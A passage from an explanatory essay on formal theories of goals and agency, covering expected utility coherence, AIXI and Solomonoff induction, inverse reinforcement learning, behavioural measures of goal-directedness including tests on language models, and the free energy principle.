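|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Boards presumably survive because outsiders rarely get the chance to exploit these circular preferences, or because voting has other benefits. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that could go into something more useful, such as understanding the stock market, where people lose money for reasons unrelated to circular preferences. Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable for an agent that describes the world in enough detail.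 Bales concludes that competence probably pushes agents towards expected utility maximisation, most strongly where they are likely to meet exploiters. This is plausible, but the strength of that push is unknown, so it doesn't establish a general law.

### Markets without a single utility function

A market can be immune to money pumps and still have no utility function. Suppose Alice and Bob trade bread and fish until neither can gain from another swap. Alice cares more about bread, with utility 2 log(bread) + log(fish), and Bob cares more about fish, with the weights reversed. Together they own 30 loaves and 30 fish.

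An outsider offers this market one loaf for one fish. If Alice owns nearly everything, a loaf is worth about two fish to her, and the market accepts. If Bob owns nearly everything, a loaf is worth about half a fish to him, and the market refuses. The totals are the same in both cases, so no utility function of total bread and total fish can describe the market's choices. Economists say such a market has no *representative agent*.

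The outsider still can't drain goods from the market. Alice and Bob accept only trades that leave them at least as well off, and if they could be as well off with fewer goods in total, they would not have finished trading with each other.

Describing the outcomes by who owns what, instead of by totals, still doesn't give the market a single utility function if each member can veto a change. Suppose Alice and Bob have £10 each, written (10, 10), and consider two other divisions, (9, 13) and (11, 11). They won't move between (10, 10) and (9, 13) in either direction, because one of them would lose. The same is true of (9, 13) and (11, 11). A utility function would therefore have to give all three divisions the same value. But both of them would agree to move from (10, 10) to (11, 11), so no such function exists.

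The defender's better answer is that competent people would accept the move to (9, 13), and Bob would then pay Alice £2, leaving them at (11, 11). Even if the rules forbid such payments, they might manage something similar. If they expect to be offered either (9, 13) or (13, 9) with equal probability, they can agree beforehand to accept whichever comes up, and each gains £1 on average.

That works for people who can negotiate and keep agreements. They also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and their utility functions can't settle this alone, because the zero and unit of each are arbitrary. The organs in a body share out limited resources but can't negotiate. Resistance to being drained is therefore probably common among systems that persist, but the coherence argument requires the stronger property of taking every available gain. This is a serious restriction for a theory meant to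 cover hearts as well as chess players.

### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if every capable agent maximised expected utility, we could not predict from that alone what any of them would do. The agent that paid three pence to get its apple back can count as a maximiser if the utility it assigns to each food depends on the time, with a banana above an apple at noon, a carrot above a banana at one o'clock, and an apple above a carrot at two o'clock. Bales gives a general recipe for this. If we assign positive utility to each action the agent takes and zero to everything else, the agent maximises its utility whatever it does.

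So the theory rules out any behaviour only if we restrict the utilities. In the fruit example, we assumed that utility depends on which fruit the person ends up with, not on the time or order of trades. Under that restriction, the circular trader is not a maximiser. Researchers can then estimate utilities from some choices and test whether they predict others, as they have begun to do with language models. We also need to restrict the probabilities, because strange enough beliefs can make any behaviour look sensible too.

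There is no short list of utility functions comparable to the list of forces in physics, just as there is none for the cost functions of optimal control. To narrow them down, Bales suggests looking at how developers train AI systems, or arguing that successful agents will have fairly simple utility functions. Either could work, but he notes that once we know an agent's likely goals, we may learn more from them than from expected utility theory.

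### AIXI in one line

Expected utility theory leaves both P and U open. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an ideal agent for which a single equation fixes both. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, combined decision theory with a method of prediction due to Ray Solomonoff. The agent is now known as AIXI. In each cycle k it takes an action aₖ, then receives an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ, until its life ends at cycle m. The version in Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, is

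```
aₖ  =  arg max    Σ     ⋯   max    Σ     [rₖ + ⋯ + rₘ]    Σ   2^(−ℓ(q))
           aₖ    oₖrₖ       aₘ    oₘrₘ                    q
```

where the last sum covers every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. It is easiest to read from right to left:

- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. (It is unrelated to the utility U.)
- Each program q is a hypothesis about the world. Given the agent's actions, it prints the observations and rewards that follow. Only programs that reproduce the agent's whole history so far can contribute to the sum.
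- ℓ(q) is the length of the program in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its weight. Every extra bit halves the weight, which favours simple hypotheses.
- The square bracket contains the total reward from now until the end, which takes the place of utility.
- Each Σ over observations and rewards averages over what might happen next, and each max assumes that the agent will then choose its best action. This alternation is Bellman's principle again, with the whole history as the state.

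Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80 and 20 per cent after rescaling. The left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right button gives a reward of 0 under the shorter program and 3 under the longer one.

With one press remaining, the right button gives an average reward of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, less than the 1 from the left button, so AIXI presses left. With three presses remaining, pressing left every time earns 3. Starting with the right button earns 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 under the shorter program and 9 under the longer one, for a weighted average of 3.4. AIXI therefore tries the right button, and if that gives no reward, it discards the longer program and goes back to the left. The equation has no separate rule for curiosity, and AIXI explores here because exploring has the highest expected reward.

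### Why the prediction half works

Removing the actions and rewards leaves *Solomonoff induction*, a way to predict any sequence that a computer could generate. It weights each program q of length ℓ(q) by 2^(−ℓ(q)), discards those whose output doesn't match the data, and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

A short argument shows why this works for a fixed sequence of zeros and ones. The total weight of all the programs starts at no more than 1. Whenever the vote is wrong, the programs that voted for the wrong symbol had at least half of the voting weight, and they drop out. After n mistakes, the remaining programs therefore have a total weight of at most 2^(−n). But the shortest program that generates the sequence never drops out. Its length in bits, K, is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and its weight is 2^(−K), so n can't be larger than K. A sequence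 with a 100-bit program can cause at most 100 mistakes, however long it runs.

Hutter uses AIXI to argue that ideal rational behaviour can have a simple description. Repeating the rule z → z² + c produces endlessly detailed fractals, and the complexity of chemistry comes from a compact physical theory, so he sees no reason why intelligence should be different. He claims this simplicity only for the ideal, and expects models of human intelligence to be messy. He also says that many traits of intelligence, such as creativity and logical reasoning, should emerge from the AIXI equation, but that most of these claims still need proof.

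AIXI is the best evidence so far that a general theory of goal-directed behaviour can be short. The same equation covers chess, navigation and poker. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) restates AIXI's main guarantee, that no agent earns more expected reward than AIXI on average over all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more. This holds almost by definition, since AIXI maximises that average. The reward comes from outside, like the cost function in a control problem, so AIXI doesn't explain why anything has the goal it has.

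### It cannot be computed

No computer can run AIXI. To find the weights, it would have to determine which programs eventually print the right output and which run forever, and no general method can do that. A computer can produce better and better approximations to AIXI's choices, but it can't calculate how close they are.

Hutter's *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) constructs a computable version that outperforms any other agent limited to time t and length l. Its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l, so to compete with agents of only 100 bits it would need about 10³⁰ times as long as they do. A much rougher approximation, from 2011, learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man without being given the rules. Approximations also lose some of the theory's brevity, because computable predictors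 that can handle complex sequences must themselves be complex, as Shane Legg has proved.

The comparison with frictionless motion works even less well for AIXI than for chess. Nobody can calculate what AIXI would do in a rich environment, so nobody can measure how far a real agent departs from it.

### It depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. This matters little for Solomonoff induction, because changing the machine changes the bound on mistakes only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no similar guarantee.

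Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives a large weight to one particular world. This world behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain routine, but gives it zero reward forever if it ever departs from the routine. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and the machine makes AIXI give this world a probability of 10/11. Departing from the routine can then earn at most 1/11 on average, or about 0.09. If the routine earns more than 0.1, AIXI will never depart from it. AIXI will also never find out that it is in a normal world without this penalty, because the two worlds look identical to an agent that follows the routine.

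The routine could be a poor one. If it predicts only every third digit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will earn 1/3 per digit, while an agent that tossed a coin would earn 1/2. Solomonoff induction does not have this problem because it receives data whatever it predicts, whereas AIXI has to act to get the data that would correct it.

Leike and Hutter also show that, with a suitable choice of machine, almost any behaviour, even doing nothing, can score close to the maximum on the measure of intelligence built from AIXI. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. This is the triviality objection again, except that the free choice is now of probabilities instead of utilities.

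One remedy is to require a natural machine, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of one. Requiring that the machine can easily imitate an ordinary one doesn't rule out the machine in the example, which needs at most four extra bits to do so. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) discusses a broader view among philosophers that every method of learning from experience rests on prior assumptions, so no prior is truly universal. Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than AIXI would. This guarantees good long-run performance in a weak sense, but the agent must sometimes try actions it expects to be disastrous.

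### It stands outside the world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player, who sees the screen and presses buttons but is not inside the game. Nothing in the environment can change how AIXI chooses its actions. But a real agent runs on hardware that can overheat, and someone may copy or reprogram the agent. AIXI also can't represent another AIXI, because it considers only worlds that a computer could generate, and AIXI isn't computable.

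The simplest repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with its observations, as one long sequence. Wyeth and Hutter prove that even in a world where each observation just copies the last action, there are some sequences of actions for which the agent never reliably learns the pattern. These sequences are uncomputable, and the agent might never produce one. A technical correction to the probabilities solves the problem for worlds without randomness, but whether it works for random worlds is an open question.

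More elaborate versions model agents and the worlds they reason about as the same kind of program, using a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that consult it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses one to construct agents that hold consistent beliefs about each other. These agents are still uncomputable, but a computer can approximate them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Two copies of such an agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would defect under standard game theory. A single equation like AIXI's therefore no longer determines what an ideal agent does, because that depends on how the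 agent reasons about itself.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes another variant, AIQI, which has no explicit model of the world. AIQI directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, picks the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee prove that it eventually gets arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour if the true pattern of rewards is among its hypotheses. This condition is demanding because the pattern depends on AIQI's own future choices. But the result shows that an agent can become nearly optimal without an explicit world model, even if its choices would still reveal a great deal about its world. AIQI also behaves differently from AIXI when they have to learn from another agent's experience.

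### How good are approximations?

Real systems can only approximate these ideals, so it matters whether small errors have small effects. This is a practical question for language models, because training a network to predict varied sequences pushes it towards something like Solomonoff's weighted vote. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, find that a small shortfall in training adds only a small error on average, but in an individual environment the added error can be as large as the shortfall multiplied by 2^K, where K is the environment's complexity in bits. If the shortfall is a thousandth of a bit and K is 30, the added error can be about a million, up to a constant factor, whereas the ideal predictor's total error would be of the order of 30.

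For example, a predictor might be perfect except after one very rare opening sequence. That sequence almost never occurs in training, so the flaw barely affects its training performance. But in an environment that always begins with that sequence, the predictor can be wrong for a very long time.

Acting on predictions can make this worse. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that the effects of a rare environment and a rare action on an agent's error can multiply. Always taking an action that was tried only once in a thousand times in training can multiply the error by another thousand. An agent that plans is likely to find such actions because it searches for high predicted rewards, and some of the highest predictions will be mistakes about actions that were rare in training.

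## Can we tell from behaviour whether a system has a goal, and which?

Newton's law of cooling predicts the temperature of a cup of tea after ten minutes, and anyone can check the prediction with a thermometer. A claim about a chess player's goal is harder to check, because an observer sees only the moves, which depend on both what the player wants and how the player searches for a move. Machine learning researchers call the problem of inferring a goal from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*, and they usually write the goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation.

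### One path, several costs

The trolley in the optimal control example followed dx/dt = −2x because its controller minimised x² + u²/4, summed over time. An observer who knows only this equation can't recover that cost, because other costs produce the same motion. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation also gives u = −2x for the cost x⁴ + u⁴/48, which makes an error of 2 metres sixteen times as bad as an error of 1 metre, instead of four times. It gives u = −2x again for the cost x² + u²/6 if later costs are discounted at a rate of 1, because the smaller penalty on effort offsets the discounting.

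A cost function that is zero everywhere also fits, because it makes every control equally good. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) traces this observation to Stuart Russell in 1998 and to Andrew Ng and Russell in 2000.

The system may also have no controller. A tank that drains through a long thin tube loses water at a rate proportional to its depth, so the depth can obey the same equation as the trolley's distance from the mark. Disturbing the two systems doesn't help us tell them apart, because both return at the same rate after someone knocks the trolley away or pours extra water into the tank.

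Changing the situation tells us more. Suppose we bend the track so that an uncontrolled trolley would drift away from the mark at a speed equal to its distance from it. If each controller solves its problem again for the bent track, the controls come apart. For the tank, the corresponding change is an inflow proportional to the depth, which leaves the leak as it was:

| What produces the behaviour | Original situation | Changed situation |
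|---|---|---|
| Cost x² + u²/4 | −2x | −3.24x |
| Cost x² + u²/6, discounted | −2x | −3x |
| Cost x⁴ + u⁴/48 | −2x | −2.44x |
| A leaking tank | −2x | −2x |

A trolley that only stored the formula u = −2x would match the tank in both columns. But if a system behaves optimally, watching it in enough different environments removes this ambiguity, except for a harmless choice of zero and unit, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper's own theorem concerns systems that make mistakes.

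### Wanting and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and all their biases. A pair (p, R) fits a person with policy π if

p(R) = π

They assume the observer already knows the person's policy π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so more observation can't help.

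Take someone who plays chess and nearly always loses. We would probably say that they want to win and plan badly. But three odd readings fit every move equally well:

| Reading | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect planner | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| A perfectly bad planner | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
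| A planner that wants nothing | does what the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

A preference for simple explanations can't rule out these odd readings, although scientists usually deal with odd explanations that way. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the readings are about as simple as the simplest explanation that fits the person. Suppose the shortest pair that fits takes a million bits to write down. Running its planner on its reward gives the person's policy, and a short extra program, of perhaps a few hundred bits, can then turn that policy into any row of the table. Each odd reading is therefore at most a few hundred bits longer than the shortest pair.

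The same argument applies to any sensible reading. If a planner p and reward R fit the behaviour, they still fit when both are negated, because the two reversals cancel. The negated pair takes only a few more bits to describe, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a poor player who wants to win from a player who wants to lose and reliably works against their own wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language in which the conversions are short. They also conjecture that the sensible reading is considerably longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes those choices, but not how much of each choice was a mistake.

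All these readings predict the same behaviour, so the choice between them matters for helping someone but not for predicting what they do. A chess teacher, for example, would offer lessons under one reading and leave the player alone under another. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever policy a helper follows, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

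Newton's second law has a similar ambiguity, since an acceleration alone gives only the ratio of force to mass. Physicists resolve it by applying the same force to different bodies. We can't resolve the ambiguity here in the corresponding way, by studying many people who share a planner but want different things, because the perfect planner in the table fits all of them, each with a different reward.

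### What breaks the tie

To infer goals from behaviour, Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about what people want or how they plan, which they call *normative assumptions*. The usual one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely to take an action the higher its value. This excludes the perfectly bad planner, but it treats mistakes as random, so someone who makes the same mistake every day will appear to want its result.

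People routinely judge what others want and what mistakes they have made, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. That seems right, but it is a problem for a compact theory, because an assumption detailed enough to separate human wishes from human errors may hold only for humans. We couldn't then use it to interpret the behaviour of a slime mould.

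The theorem treats the policy as the only evidence, so it is less discouraging for systems whose inner workings we can examine. An engineer who opens the trolley's controller may find a stored cost function and a procedure that searches for its minimum. The odd readings would then be wrong about how the controller works, even though they still fit the trolley's behaviour.

### Is there a goal at all?

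Perhaps we can tell that a system has a goal without knowing exactly which one. Several groups have tried to define what it means for a system to have a goal, most of them starting from Dennett's intentional stance.

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, an observer attributes to a system an imagined environment ε, which responds to the system's actions and sometimes produces a signal for success. The environment stands for both the system's beliefs and its goal. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy π is the best one for that environment:

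π maximises P(success at least once | π, ε)

The imagined environment need not resemble the real one, and the system need not be able to detect its own success. If it can't, it appears to an observer to update its beliefs as if it had failed, however unlikely failure is. Suppose the system needs to succeed only once, and its first attempt succeeds with probability 0.9. After a success, only action A can produce another, and after a failure, only action B can produce a success. The system should always choose B, because A can only repeat a success it has already had.

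On this definition, every system has some goal, even if only a trivial one. Some goal singles out a system's exact behaviour if and only if the system is deterministic, because the goal can be as trivial as a utility function that rewards whatever an agent does. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* calls this result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for recognising agents by their behaviour. The framework leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others.

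Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, measure that usefulness. They compare two kinds of explanation. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* mostly takes the best action for some goal. Let M_d be the probability that the devices, weighted by their prior plausibility, give to the observed behaviour, and M_g the same for the agents. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

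P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

One test of this method used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The question was whether the triangle was better explained as a device, which chose each move from its last move and whatever was in front of it, or as an agent heading for one of the balloons. The odds were more than 900 to 1 for an agent when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and more than 100 million to 1 for a device when it ran in circles. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because no simple rule would have got it there.

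Whether a system looks like an agent can depend heavily on what the observer assumes about agents. In one trajectory, a triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. The triangle was overwhelmingly likely to be an agent if the observer assumed that agents can change their goals, but it looked more like a device if the observer assumed that they can't.

The forum post *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* makes a related proposal, to measure how much shorter a description of a system becomes when it gives the system's goal instead of its behaviour. The saving would be enormous for a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and zero for a pocket calculator. But a measure based on length alone has a problem, which Orseau and colleagues also discuss. A device can contain a planning program, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that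 program to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a description takes to run.

### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could be described as trying to stop the water, but it isn't an agent by this definition because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

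Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

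The experimenter now changes one fact at a time and lets the mouse learn about the change. If the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse should choose left. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, it should again choose left in order to end up on the right. Formally, a fact W influences the mouse's decision rule if, with everything else held fixed, there are two settings w and w′ for which

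P(rule | do(W = w)) ≠ P(rule | do(W = w′))

The symbol "do" means that the experimenter sets W, instead of just observing it.

A further experiment distinguishes the goal from the means. Suppose the mouse gets cheese with the same probability wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies every decision and every goal, provided that any agents present always respond optimally to the changes. A real animal that fails to adapt may lack the goal, or it may not have noticed the change.

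### A score for a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a numerical score for how goal-directed a system is. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming it has a goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

For a single choice, the prediction takes this form:

π_β(d | s) = e^(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ e^(β E[U | d′, s])

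Here s is the situation, d is an action, U is the supposed utility, and β measures how reliably the system pursues it. When β is zero the prediction is pure chance, and when β is very large the system always takes the best action. With n available actions, the score is

MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

The average runs over what the system actually does.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on one side and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)), which equals 0.8 when β is log 2. With natural logarithms, the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. Other mice compare as follows:

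| Probability of moving towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

The score measures the evidence that the mouse is pursuing cheese. A mouse that moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8 typically scores about 1.9 over ten choices, so its moves are about seven times as probable under cheese-seeking as under random movement. If the mouse always moves towards the cheese, its ten moves are 1,024 times as probable.

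The last two rows look strange because a mouse that always avoids cheese scores as high as one that always seeks it. This is the reversed pair from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Because β can be negative, the score doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that hates cheese and plans as badly as possible. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score, which would amount to a normative assumption.

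MEG also falls when a goal is easy. In a small grid world, the score of an optimal policy dropped as the experimenters enlarged the area that counted as success, because more policies succeeded by accident. At the extreme, if a maze contains no cheese, every mouse scores zero. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that MEG then cannot distinguish a mouse searching for cheese from one wandering about.

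A more serious weakness is that MEG compares the goal-based explanation only with random choice. If we describe the leaking tank as choosing between draining and holding its water, it gets the top score of 0.69 for the goal of being empty, because it always drains. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the goal with a mechanical rule, and the causal test avoids it by changing what draining would achieve.

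*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* also discusses how finely we should describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, only the protein in it, or an end to hunger, and no single maze can distinguish all of these. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) suggests an approach by defining a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Someone who only wants to reach the park treats all routes there as equivalent, while someone who also wants coffee distinguishes the routes that pass a café from the rest. On this view, we can learn how fine a goal is by testing which differences the agent ignores, which takes more experiments but is possible in principle.

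### Measuring a language model

Language models raise a practical version of the same problem, since a model that fails at a task may be unable to do it or may not be pursuing it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by measuring a model's abilities, then working out how well it would do if it used them fully. In its tasks, a model measures and stacks blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Each measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, and the model is told that it can repeat them. For an 8-centimetre block, a single measurement is typically off by 0.8 centimetres, whereas the average of sixteen is off by 0.2. A model that can take averages but stops after one measurement is therefore not using its full ability. The paper found that this kind of goal-directedness was measurably different from performance.

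Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside the model they tested. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, a text version of a whole grid and asked it to walk to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 and from completely open to maze-like, with ten random grids of each kind and ten attempts at each grid.

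The model's moves were optimal 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. The rate fell from 100 per cent on open grids to 67 per cent in mazes. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just favouring certain directions.

In another test, the model had to fetch a key to open a door on its way, and it succeeded every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door but left the key, now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys are worth having. So the goal in the prompt doesn't fully account for the model's behaviour, even in such a simple task.

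A small neural network was trained to estimate the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. The decoded map was right for about 70 per cent of the squares and usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the decoded map. This suggests that the model often pursued the right goal with a wrong picture of the grid.

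That figure probably overstates the effect. There are only four possible moves, and more than one is often optimal, so some mistakes will fit a wrong map by chance. It is also unclear whether the model used the map. When the researchers altered the activity in a single layer at the places where they had read the map, the model's moves didn't change. The experiment shows how evidence from inside a system can distinguish a mistaken belief from a missing goal. But the researchers had set the goal themselves, so they did not have to infer it.

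### Does it matter that the answer depends on the observer?

The formal definitions give different answers even for a thermostat:

| Definition | Question | Answer for a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| *Formalising the intentional stance 1* | Is its behaviour optimal for some goal? | Yes, as for every system |
| Orseau and colleagues | Does a goal explain it better than a rule? | About equally well |
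| Kenton and colleagues | Would it adapt if its actions had other effects? | No, unless its designers count as part of the system |
| MacDermott and colleagues | How much better than chance does a goal predict it? | 0.69, the most possible with two actions |

The designers matter because a thermostat wired to an air conditioner keeps following its old rule, but people who knew about the air conditioner would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues think this dependence on the designers is informative, since simple agents often get their goal-directedness from whatever process made them. Similarly, an AI policy that has stopped learning generally isn't an agent on their definition, but the policy together with its training is.

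Abel and colleagues argue that such disagreements are unavoidable because agency depends on a frame of reference. To decide whether something is an agent, an observer has to make four choices:

- where the system's boundary lies
- which variables to use in deciding whether the system causes its own actions
- what distinguishes a meaningful goal from a trivial one
- which changes in behaviour count as adaptation

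We can count a stick as part of the person holding it, or not. A thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if its rule has to change. Abel and colleagues argue philosophically for their claim and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, for later.

Velocity depends on a frame of reference but is still objective. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30 is moving at 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Similarly, once someone has fixed the boundary, the variables and the test, whether the thermostat adapts is a matter of fact. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* therefore goes too far when it infers from the role of the observer's model that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure.

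Unlike agency, however, velocity has a rule for converting between frames. Anyone can convert the passenger's speed from one frame to the other by adding 30. Some facts are also the same in every frame, such as whether two passengers collide. Without a conversion rule for agency, two people who disagree about a thermostat can only note that they made different choices.

A few results connect one frame with another. MEG stays the same if we multiply the utility by a nonzero constant or add a constant to it. MacDermott and colleagues also prove an inequality between different choices of goal. If a mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, then it scores at least as high for the cheese as for hunger. As with Solomonoff induction, changing the programming language changes the result by at most a constant, though possibly a large one. These results cover only small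 changes of frame, and none shows how the answer changes when we move the boundary to include a thermostat's designers.

Another response is to look for a frame that belongs to the system itself, much as a train has a frame in which it is at rest. In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) propose that organisms compress the details of their own chemistry into a few large-scale variables, which then constrain the chemistry. The bacterium *E. coli*, for instance, turns down its genes for respiration when it gets warmer, because in its usual environments warmth precedes a loss of oxygen. If the environment reverses this association, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response. So the link between warmth and oxygen is part of how the bacterium works, regardless of the observer. This is a reasonable place to look for a natural frame, but observers still have to discover which variables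 the organism uses, and the paper doesn't give a general procedure for finding them.

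## Can goals be derived from physics or from natural selection?

In optimal control an engineer supplies the goal, and in inverse reinforcement learning an observer guesses it. A more ambitious theory would derive goals from something without goals, such as the laws of physics or natural selection. Researchers have proposed three short equations as starting points: the free energy principle, causal entropic forces and the Price equation.

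### Free energy

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from the fact that living things keep to a narrow range of states. A fish is nearly always in water, and soon dies if it stays out. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (Friston and Ao, 2012) defines an agent by this range. Each state has a probability p, which is how often the agent is in it, and a *surprisal*, −log p. For a fish, being in water has a low surprisal and being on land has a high one. An agent that persists must keep its average surprisal low, and Friston and Ao argue that this is enough to explain adaptive behaviour without a reward or cost function.

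A fish can't work out the surprisal of its sensations directly, because it would have to add up everything in the sea that might cause them. Friston therefore uses a second quantity, the *variational free energy*:

F = −log p(b) + D[q(y) ‖ p(y | b)]

Here b is what the fish senses, y is the state of its surroundings, and q is its current belief about y. D measures how far that belief is from the correct probabilities of y given b. Since D is never negative, F is never below the surprisal.

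Suppose a fish spends 80 per cent of its time in cool water and 20 per cent in warm water, and that warm water means it is in the shallows with probability 0.9. It now feels warm water but thinks it equally likely to be in the shallows or the depths. With natural logarithms, its free energy is 2.12, and it can lower this in two ways:

| | Surprisal | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm water, belief 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.51 | 2.12 |
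| Warm water, belief 0.9 | 1.61 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Cool water, correct belief | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |

Correcting the belief is perception, and swimming down to cool water is action. The appeal of the principle is that one quantity covers both.

However, the fish's preference for cool water came from the 80 per cent figure. A familiar objection is that an animal trying to avoid surprise should find a dark room and stay there. Friston answers that a dark room is surprising to an animal that normally eats and explores. This answer works only because p already includes whatever the animal tends to do.

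### From persistence to inference

In 2013 Friston made a stronger claim, that any persisting system with the right kind of boundary will look as if it is drawing inferences about its surroundings. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, lay out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. *The system persists.* Its state x follows a differential equation with random noise, dx/dt = f(x) + ω, and the long-run probability p*(x) of finding it in each state stays the same.
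2. *It has a boundary.* The state has external, sensory, active and internal parts. The external and internal parts influence each other only through the sensory and active parts, which form the *Markov blanket*. A cell's membrane is the usual example.
3. *Its drift opposes the noise.* Noise keeps spreading the system over more states, so f must push it back towards probable ones. In symbols, f = (Γ + R)∇log p*, where Γ is the strength of the noise and R adds a circulation along lines of equal probability.
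4. *Its inside reduces surprisal.* After averaging over the external states, the internal and active states also tend to move towards lower surprisal.
5. *Internal states stand for beliefs.* Each internal state λ labels a belief q(y | λ) about the outside. According to Friston's "free energy lemma", one can rewrite the motion in step 4 as a descent on F.
6. *The beliefs are correct.* If reducing surprisal and reducing F produce the same motion, D makes no difference to it. Friston concludes that D is zero, so the internal states "appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference".

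Much of this applies to a cup of tea. If draughts make its temperature fluctuate around that of the room, the tea obeys the cooling law with noise added:

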